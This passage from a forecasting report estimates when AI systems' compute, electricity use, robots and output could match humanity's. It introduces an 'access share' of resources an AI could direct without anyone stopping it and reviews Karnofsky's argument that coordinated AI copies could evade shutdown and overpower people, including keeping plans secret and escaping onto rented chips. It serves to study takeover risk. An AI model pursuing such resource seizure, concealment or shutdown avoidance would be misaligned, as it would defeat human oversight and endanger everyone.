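The foundation also argues that research faces diminishing returns, citing a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. This is a serious objection to models in which growth depends on new ideas, including Sytsma's. But it doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no research and in which growth comes from building more of the same machines.

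Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that widespread automation will occur and explosive growth will follow by 2100. They give no comparable odds for 2040, so anyone forecasting for that date must estimate when robots will be able to do industrial work. The most useful new evidence would come from adapting METR's test to construction, machine repair and factory work, and timing people and robots on the same jobs.

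## Estimating what share an AI system could command

Companies, governments and households hold nearly all the world's chips, factories and lorries, and an AI system can direct only what they let it use or fail to keep from it. The access share is the fraction of a resource that one system could direct to its own ends. For each party that holds some of the resource,

access share = share held × share assigned × share directed

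The share held is the fraction of the world's total that the party owns or rents. The share assigned is the part of those holdings that the party lets the system use. The share directed is the part of the assigned resources that the system could use for its own aims without anyone stopping it. If several parties use the same system and its copies cooperate, the system's total share is the sum of the parties' results.

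At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation worldwide, or 11%. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing power that year went to running models for users. If one model did four-fifths of that work, the share assigned was 40%, and that model ran on 4.4% of the world's H100e. Nobody has measured the share directed, so the table gives results for three values. It uses a figure of about 15 equivalent workers per H100e, which follows from Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI.

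| Share directed | Access share | H100e | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% | 700,000 | 10 million |
| 5% | 0.22% | 35,000 | 510,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0044% | 700 | 10,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share an AI system could direct. Plausible values for that share differ by a factor of a thousand, while the top of the 90% interval for OpenAI's chips is less than twice the bottom.

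What an AI system could accomplish also depends on how long it has before someone intervenes, so its access share alone is a poor guide. If it directs 35,000 H100e for one day, it gets 510,000 eight-hour days of work, about as much as 2,000 people do in a year of 250 working days. If nobody notices for a year, it gets 365 times as much.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its previous estimate for early 2024 was about 60%, so these figures could be off by a few percentage points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about 25%. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave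 are probably the most important of the remaining owners.

A chip's owner, renter and user can all be different. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of it, and Anthropic's customers send many of the requests that chips like these process. SpaceX can cut the power, Anthropic decides which model runs, and the customers choose the tasks. OpenAI rents most of its 11% from companies that own the 71%, so adding owners' shares to users' shares would count the same chips twice.

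Counting only a developer's own chips can also understate how widely its model runs. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models running on chips that OpenAI doesn't operate, and Epoch AI estimates that including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. OpenAI can't redirect those chips, but if its model had aims of its own, the copies on Microsoft's chips would probably share those aims.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five developers used in December 2025, as shares of the 16 million H100e in operation.

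| Developer | H100e used | Share of the world | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 8% to 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 5% to 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 4% to 10% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 3% to 4% |

If chips take one quarter to install, the five developers together used about 38% of the H100e that were running. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million H100e were running, and the five developers used about half of them.

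Most of these chips are already in use. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as those that choose advertisements and videos. OpenAI uses half of its chips to run models for around a billion people. If it reassigned those chips, it would lose income that helps pay for them, and if a system secretly took a large part of them, customers would notice slower service. Research chips are easier to redirect because no customer is waiting for the results.

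The share held by the largest developers may rise quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers that together had 20% of the world's computing power quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The calculation is not a forecast, but growth at these rates would quadruple the access share of the developers' systems even if the companies supervised them as they do now.

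### How a system could gain more resources

AI systems currently get nearly all their resources from their owners. A system could get more if it did paid work, kept some of the earnings and used them to rent chips. At $3 an hour, renting 1% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025 would cost $4.2 billion a year. Anthropic used 7% of those chips, and it then had annualised revenue of $9 billion as well as money from investors. A system working for itself would therefore need the sales of a large company to rent even 1%. It would also have to compete with copies of the same model sold by its developer, which would lower the prices it could charge. Epoch AI also reports that hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026.

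An AI system can direct the resources of a company or public body while using very few chips, so its share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how much it commands in this way. The amount depends on how carefully people check its decisions. Suppose a manufacturer lets a system handle $500 million of purchases a year and requires a manager to approve any order over $10,000. If smaller orders make up a fifth of the total, the system directs $100 million a year and might need only a few chips to do it. If the manager approves the larger orders without reading them, the system in effect directs all $500 million. The same applies to a ministry that lets a system award contracts or a railway that lets it schedule trains.

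There is no good published estimate of how much computing power an AI system could take without permission. Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much people can divert. The median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, about 3% of all the AI computing power sold by then. They needed buyers, shipping companies and several years to do it. Running those chips also takes nearly a gigawatt of power, which would be hard to hide at a single site. An AI system acting alone would probably get far less at first, but even 0.1% of the chips in operation would be 16,000 H100e, enough to run the equivalent of about 230,000 workers.

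### Electricity, factories and transport

Chips are useful only while people keep them running. Technicians replace broken parts, engineers keep the electricity grid stable, and drivers deliver spare parts and fuel. If a tenth of a system's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in six and a half years, though its electricity would probably fail much sooner.

Even on an ambitious forecast, humanoid robots would do only about 1% of the world's manual work by the end of 2030. An AI system that took over every data centre before then would therefore still depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips.

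But people can keep supplying a system without agreeing with its aims. Power station staff keep the grid running for homes and hospitals, and a data centre on that grid gets electricity whatever its chips are doing. To stop supplying the system, people would have to know where it was running and agree to cut it off. If they couldn't tell which data centres it was using, they might have to shut down many that they needed.

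Automation gradually removes this dependence. A company with driverless lorries no longer needs drivers who might refuse a delivery, and a fully automated mine has no miners to go on strike. Binder makes the same point about governments, which have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines produce the wealth and do the fighting, rulers could ignore their people, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. An AI system's access share could therefore rise even if its fraction of the world's chips and factories stayed the same.

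### Karnofsky's argument, premise by premise

When Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that human-level AI systems could defeat humanity, he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument has six premises:

1. A developer builds an AI system that can do almost anything a person can do while working remotely. Karnofsky uses 2036 as an example date.
2. The computers that trained the system can then run several hundred million copies of it for a year.
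3. The copies earn money, rent more chips and make their software more efficient, until there are billions of them with an economy as large as humanity's.
4. The copies want to take power from people, and they coordinate to do it.
5. They secure enough computers and property that people can't shut them down.
6. From there, they gain enough military strength to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to later posts. He therefore concludes that AI could defeat humanity if it tried, and he thinks this alone should worry people. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

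The step from the second premise to the third is doubtful, because several hundred million new workers would be hard to use within a year. Someone would have to divide the work, check it and stop the copies from duplicating it. Software and trading could absorb many of the copies, but new drugs would still need trials, and new machines factories. If competitors built similar systems within a year or two, the first developer might not have time to use its workforce to acquire physical resources.

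A system this valuable would probably become a matter of national security well before 2036. Rival states would watch it closely and might sabotage it. But a government that feared sabotage might put the system in a fortified data centre with its own power supply. People would then have given it much of the protection that the fifth premise requires, for reasons unrelated to the system's aims.

The fourth premise matters most for the access share. Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments is no protection if the AI systems side with one another against people. He is answering some people's objection that this spread would stop any one company or government from dominating the rest. If only copies of OpenAI's models cooperated, they would run on about 11% of the chips now in operation, plus those in other companies' data centres. If the systems of all five developers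 cooperated, the figure would be 38%.

Copies of one model could probably predict one another well, and developers train them to work in teams, but keeping a plan secret would be harder. If each copy independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting the plan to people, 1,000 copies would have a 37% chance of keeping it secret, and 10,000 would have almost no chance. Real copies aren't independent, though. If a model never reports its own copies, adding more of them wouldn't make the plan any likelier to get out, which would favour the AI side. Researchers would therefore learn more about Karnofsky's argument by testing whether models report one another than by counting chips more accurately.

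### Having enough for one aim

Karnofsky compares the total number and resources of AI systems with those of people. But a group doesn't need to match humanity's total to achieve one aim, because people spend most of their resources on other things. The relevant ratio is

(AI's resources × fraction spent on the aim) ÷ (people's resources × fraction spent on preventing it)

Suppose AI systems have 1% of the world's labour and use all of it to pursue one aim, while people use 0.1% of theirs to prevent it. The AI systems then put in ten times as much work as people do. If people raised their fraction 400-fold, to 40%, which is about the fraction the United States spent on the Second World War, they would put in 40 times as much work as the AI systems.

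Mobilising takes time. The American war effort needed about three years to reach its peak. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but points out that revolutions often go quickly from apparent calm to open fighting. An AI system would be most dangerous if it could achieve its aim before people mobilised, or if the aim were much easier to achieve than to prevent. Neither condition requires the system to match humanity's total resources. A system with more labour than all of humanity could still fail if it couldn't get the steel, land or weapons it needed in time.

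Switching off computers would be much quicker than mobilising an economy. Because five companies own 71% of AI computing power, a few decisions could shut down most of it. Karnofsky accepts that people could disable a few large sites, so his argument depends on the fifth premise. But the more work AI does, the more damage a shutdown would do, and people might hesitate to order one if the evidence were unclear.

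Using AI sparingly would reduce that problem but create another. If people allowed human-level AI on only a few chips, many others would still be available for rent. Karnofsky worries that an escaped system could then expand onto them with little competition. Limiting how many chips AI may use therefore helps much more if someone also controls access to the rest.

### Countries with a head start

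The same questions apply to a country that automates its industry before others do. If output doubles every T years, a lead of L years multiplies the country's relative output by 2^(L/T). For example, a two-year lead quadruples it when output doubles every year.

The advantage would be smaller in the early years, when growth is slower. In Binder's transition model, at current utilisation and central labour cost, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and quadruples after 6.2. If two equal countries began two years apart, the leader's output would have quadrupled by the time the follower's had doubled, so the leader would be producing only twice as much. At the model's long-run pace of one doubling every 1.3 years, the ratio would settle at about 2.9.

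A country's share also depends on its starting size. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its output grew fourfold while all other countries' output stayed the same, its share would be 57%. If every country then grew at the same rate, its share would stay at 57%.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what happens if growth also gets faster as an economy gets bigger. In its simplest model, output after t years is

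Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The table applies this to a country or trading bloc with 60% of world output that stops trading with the rest.

| Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 960 | 107 | 90% |

A country that starts with less than half of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world by cutting off trade, because the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so they could try it as a bloc. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. If output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, as Forethought imagines, it would take about 19 months to recover with yearly doubling.

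Copying is a bigger obstacle. Forethought expects American AI companies to sell their systems' advice to factories in countries such as Germany, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. New robots would then spread abroad from the start, unless a determined government prevented it. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagrees, arguing that secrets will leak less once AI systems do the research and no people know the important details. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough lead could outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is stronger for software than for robots, because buyers can take robots apart.

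A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest in nine months. If it doubled every year, overtaking would take 8.6 years even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow, and the company's monopoly is unlikely to last that long. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than it first did, because the company's AI might by then be well beyond human level.

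*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) simulates when a head start in AI lasts. The leader starts three months to two years ahead of the follower in AI technology, its use and the hardware to run it. In about a fifth of the simulations, the follower catches up. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the lead and how fast investment adjusts, the leader's income reaches at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer lead makes the gap larger but hardly affects how often the follower catches up.

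These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. In 96% of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, a technological lead reinforces itself, as it might if AI improved its own software. Sytsma drew the rate at which this happens evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of all his simulations had a self-reinforcing lead from the start. The results are more useful for showing when a follower can still respond. If the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevent a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without a self-reinforcing lead, but in only 12% of cases with one.

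Extra output gives a country military power only if the country uses it to make weapons that work against its rivals. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. That would require the extra output to come with better technology, whereas Binder's calculation assumes growth from making more of the same machines. Even without better technology, a country with four times its rival's output could match the rival's wartime spending of 40% of output by spending 10% of its own. A rival with nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, because it would need only enough surviving weapons to strike back.

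## Putting the estimates together

To estimate when AI's resources will match humanity's, a forecaster needs the human total H, the AI total A, the access share s, and G, the factor by which AI's total grows each year relative to the human one. A system that commands a share s of AI's resources starts with A × s. Measured against a constant human total, it has A × s × G^t after t years. The two sides are equal when

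A × s × G^t = H

Taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(H / (A × s)) / ln G

For computing power, H is 8.2 billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s. A is the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so the human total is 410 times as large. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and s is 1 (all AI systems together), the crossing time is ln 410 / ln 3.3, or 5.0 years, which puts the crossing at the start of 2031. The world's population grows less than 1% a year, which delays the crossing by about two weeks.

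Each factor of ten in H, A or s moves the crossing date by ln 10 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.9 years. The crossing would therefore come at the end of 2032 if a brain needed 10^16 FLOP/s, or if the access share were a tenth.

At the more recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the crossing comes after 6.6 years, in mid-2032, and each factor of ten moves that date by 2.5 years.

### Checking the date against electricity

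These dates assume that the chips will have enough power. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, puts the world's AI chips at 17.1 million H100e. The chips alone need 11.8 gigawatts, or 0.69 kilowatts per H100e. Whole data centres, including servers and cooling, need 29.6 gigawatts, or 1.73 kilowatts per H100e. Dividing by 20 million H100e instead would lower both per-H100e figures by about 15%.

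Matching 8.2 billion human brains takes 8.2 billion H100 equivalents (H100e). At today's efficiency, the chips alone would need 5.7 terawatts, and the data centres would need 14.2 terawatts in total. The world generates 3.7 terawatts of electricity.

Chips will need less power per operation by then. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan gives an improvement of 1.34-fold a year, taken from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Nvidia's recent chips have improved more slowly, by about 1.25-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures. The A100, the company's main AI chip in early 2022, needs 1.27 kilowatts per H100e, and the B300 of late 2025 needs 0.55. Most of that improvement came with the H100 in 2022.

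Growth in AI computing power may also slow. IT-Online's *AI infrastructure spending is breaking records* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC expects spending on AI infrastructure to rise from $334 billion in 2025 to $902 billion in 2029, or 1.28-fold a year. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, computing power would grow 1.9-fold a year. The forecast already looks too low for 2026, since five large technology companies raised their capital spending in the third quarter by 118% from a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. But 1.9-fold a year is a reasonable slow case for a whole decade, because spending can't keep doubling.

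The table shows how much power the data centres would need at the crossing. It assumes world electricity generation grows 3.6% a year, the IEA's forecast for demand growth in 2026.

| Chip growth per year | Crossing | Power needed, efficiency up 1.34-fold a year | Power needed, efficiency up 1.25-fold a year | World generation by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | start of 2031 | 3.2 terawatts | 4.6 terawatts | 4.4 terawatts |
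| 2.5-fold | mid-2032 | 2.1 terawatts | 3.3 terawatts | 4.6 terawatts |
| 1.9-fold | spring 2035 | 0.9 terawatts | 1.8 terawatts | 5.1 terawatts |

The first row is not believable because, even with the faster efficiency gains, AI would need about three-quarters of the world's electricity, which is ten times RAND's highest projection for AI data centres in 2030. If the number of chips grows more slowly, AI needs less power at the crossing because the chips have had longer to become more efficient.

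A crossing requires enough electricity as well as enough chips. Suppose AI received all the growth in the world's electricity consumption from 2026 onwards, at 3.6% a year, and everyone else's use stayed level. Data centres running at full power could then support 8.2 billion H100e by mid-2034 if efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, or by early 2036 if it improves 1.25-fold. With 2.5-fold chip growth, electricity would therefore delay the crossing from 2032 to between 2034 and 2036. Building enough power stations to expand supply by more than 3.6% a year could bring these dates forward, but construction would have to start soon.

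### Which inputs move the date most

The next table starts from the mid-2032 date, before any delay from electricity, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|
| A brain needs 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.5 years earlier |
| A brain needs 10^16 FLOP/s | 2.5 years later |
| Count only the 920 million people at work at any moment | 2.4 years earlier |
| Count the operations that chips perform in practice instead of their peak | 1.7 years later |
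| Count only OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e | 2.7 years later |
| Leave out chips not yet installed | 3 months later |
| Chips grow 3.3-fold a year | 1.5 years earlier |
| Chips grow 1.9-fold a year | 2.8 years later |

Better counts of chips would therefore hardly improve the forecast. The brain estimate matters much more, because its plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, which corresponds to a difference of ten years in the forecast.

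Slower growth delays the crossing more when the gap is larger. If growth slows from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold a year, the crossing comes 2.8 years later for all AI systems together. For a single system that commands 35,000 H100e, the example used for the access share, it comes 5.8 years later, after 19.3 years instead of 13.5.

The access share can also change. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued, it would rise from 1.7 million H100e to match humanity's brains after 6.1 years. That couldn't happen if the world's chips grow 2.5-fold a year, because all of them together would take 6.6 years. OpenAI's share would reach 100% after a little over five years, so its growth would have to slow before then. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their computing power could keep growing fourfold a year only if the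 industry more than doubled its capital spending annually.

AI would match people sooner if we count agents instead of operations. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, equal to 4% to 19% of the number of people at work at any moment (920 million). If the number of agents then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 920 million between late 2029 and mid-2031. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents, already more than the number of people at work. But an agent isn't necessarily worth one worker, and these smaller models can do fewer jobs.

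More efficient software would shorten the crossing time for work of a fixed quality. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and perhaps from lower profit margins, so the figure overstates how fast the amount of computing needed has fallen. Even if that amount only halved every year, G would double from 2.5 to 5 and the 410-fold gap would close in 3.7 years. This estimate applies only to work that AI can already do.

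### Why the dates differ between resources

The same approach works for other resources. The cases below combine figures from earlier sections with a few assumptions, and all of them take s as 1:

- Computing power matches all human brains. A brain needs 10^14, 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP/s in the early, central and late cases, and chips grow 3.3-fold, 2.5-fold or 1.9-fold a year.
- AI uses as much electricity as the rest of the world. It starts at 126 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 28,600. Its use grows as fast as its chips do, divided by the 1.34-fold gain in efficiency, while other demand grows 3.6%.
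- Humanoid robots do as much work as the world's 2.6 billion manual workers, which takes about 790 million robots. The fleet at the end of 2030 is 7.7, 4.7 or 1.2 million, and then doubles every 6, 12 or 16 months.
- Automated industry produces as much as the rest of the economy. Machines can do all the work from the start of 2030, 2035 or 2045, and investors put 13%, 1% or 0.1% of GDP a year into the new sector, which grows at a continuous rate of 0.56.

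The last column shows how much later the central date would be for a single system that commanded 1% of AI's total.

| Resource | Early | Central | Late | Delay with a 1% access share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2029 | 2032 | 2038 | 5 years |
| Electricity | 2032 | 2035 | 2043 | 8 years |
| Robots | 2034 | 2038 | 2043 | 7 years |
| Total production | 2034 | 2044 | 2058 | 8 years |

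In the central case, AI overtakes the rest of the world in electricity use three years after it overtakes human brains in computing power, although the electricity gap starts smaller. The world uses 227 times as much electricity as AI, while human brains have 410 times the computing power of AI's chips. Electricity takes longer because AI's use of it grows only 1.8-fold a year relative to everyone else's, while AI's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

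Total production needs a different formula, the one for the transition from today's economy, because automated industry starts from almost nothing and grows partly through outside investment. The date for total production has the widest range because it also depends on when machines can do all the work.

These dates are extrapolated from trends and don't account for shortages. For AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world by 2035, the world would have to more than double its generation in under ten years. If supply grew only 3.6% a year and everyone else's use stayed level, AI couldn't reach that point until about 2045.

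A plausible date can become implausible once we account for the share of the world's computing power that a system can use. A system with a 1% share would match humanity's brains in 2037 only if the world's data centres then had 48 terawatts of electric power, 13 times the world's average output in 2025.

### Combining ranges by simulation

The early and late cases change several inputs at once, so they don't show how likely each date is. A simulation can estimate that by drawing a value for each input from its range, calculating the crossing date and repeating this thousands of times. If 5% of the dates fall before 2028 and 5% after 2037, the years between form a 90% interval.

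For inputs that are uncertain by several factors of ten, the simulation should draw the exponent rather than the value itself. If it drew the brain's FLOP/s evenly between 10^13 and 10^17, 90% of the values would be above 10^16, and few would be near Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15. Drawing the exponent from a bell curve centred on 15, with a standard deviation of 1, would put 90% of the crossing dates between mid-2028 and late 2036, assuming 2.5-fold chip growth a year and every other input fixed.

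Drawing related inputs independently can produce impossible combinations. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e are about 11% of the world's operating chips if there are 16 million, and 14% if there are 12 million. A simulation that drew the share and the total separately could combine 14% with 16 million, which would give OpenAI 2.3 million H100e, or 11% with 12 million, which would give it 1.3 million. Neither result would reflect real uncertainty about OpenAI, because the 1.7 million estimate comes from the company's own power capacity. The simulation should draw OpenAI's chips and the world total, then calculate the share.

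Independent draws can also make extreme outcomes look too rare. Suppose fast growth in chips and fast growth in power supply each have a 10% chance. Independent draws would produce both in 1% of runs, but if a boom in capital spending causes both, they could happen together in nearly 10%. A better simulation would draw the growth in spending first and calculate the growth in chips and power supply from it.

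Each run should also check the limits, for example by calculating one date for chips and another for electricity and keeping the later one. In some runs AI's resources may grow no faster than humanity's, so the two never cross. An average date is then meaningless, so the forecaster should give the median and the share of runs without a crossing.

### Checking someone else's estimate

These errors are common in published comparisons, and a few minutes of arithmetic is usually enough to find them:

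- Mixed units. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, write that the world has about 20 million AI chips, but Epoch AI's figure is in H100e. If all of that computing power came from B300s, it would take only 8 million chips. Growth rates can have the same problem. The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity to run agents would cut the crossing time for computing power from 6.6 years to 3.9, but it doesn't measure FLOP/s. It will probably slow down too: according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised this capacity eightfold per chip, while the next generation should add only about 2.2-fold.
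- An old starting figure. Satariano and colleagues expect 200 million chips by the end of 2028, from a doubling about every nine months. But the 20 million describes the end of 2025. Three years of such growth is 16-fold, which would give 320 million.
- Peak figures used as averages. Business Today writes that AI data centres were using 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. That is the maximum for all the chips sold by then, and average use was probably about half as much.
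- Growth from a tiny base. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI points out that tripling every quarter means growing about 80-fold a year, which it considers unsustainable. Two years of that would bring Anthropic's revenue to nearly $200 trillion, more than the output of the whole world.
- Double counting. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that the 96 largest known AI data centres have 15.8 million H100e. Those chips are already in the sales figures, so adding them to the roughly 39 million H100e sold by September 2026 would overstate the total by 40%.
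- An unstated access share. An estimate of what "AI" could do usually assumes that all AI systems act together. At 2.5-fold growth, counting only OpenAI's chips delays the crossing by 2.7 years, and counting only 35,000 H100e delays it by almost seven.
- A limit that growth would meet before the forecast date. For chips, the quickest test is to multiply the forecast number by the power each will need. Two hundred million H100e at the end of 2028 would need about 145 gigawatts, or 4% of the electricity generated in 2025, which is difficult but possible. A crossing at the start of 2031 fails the same test.
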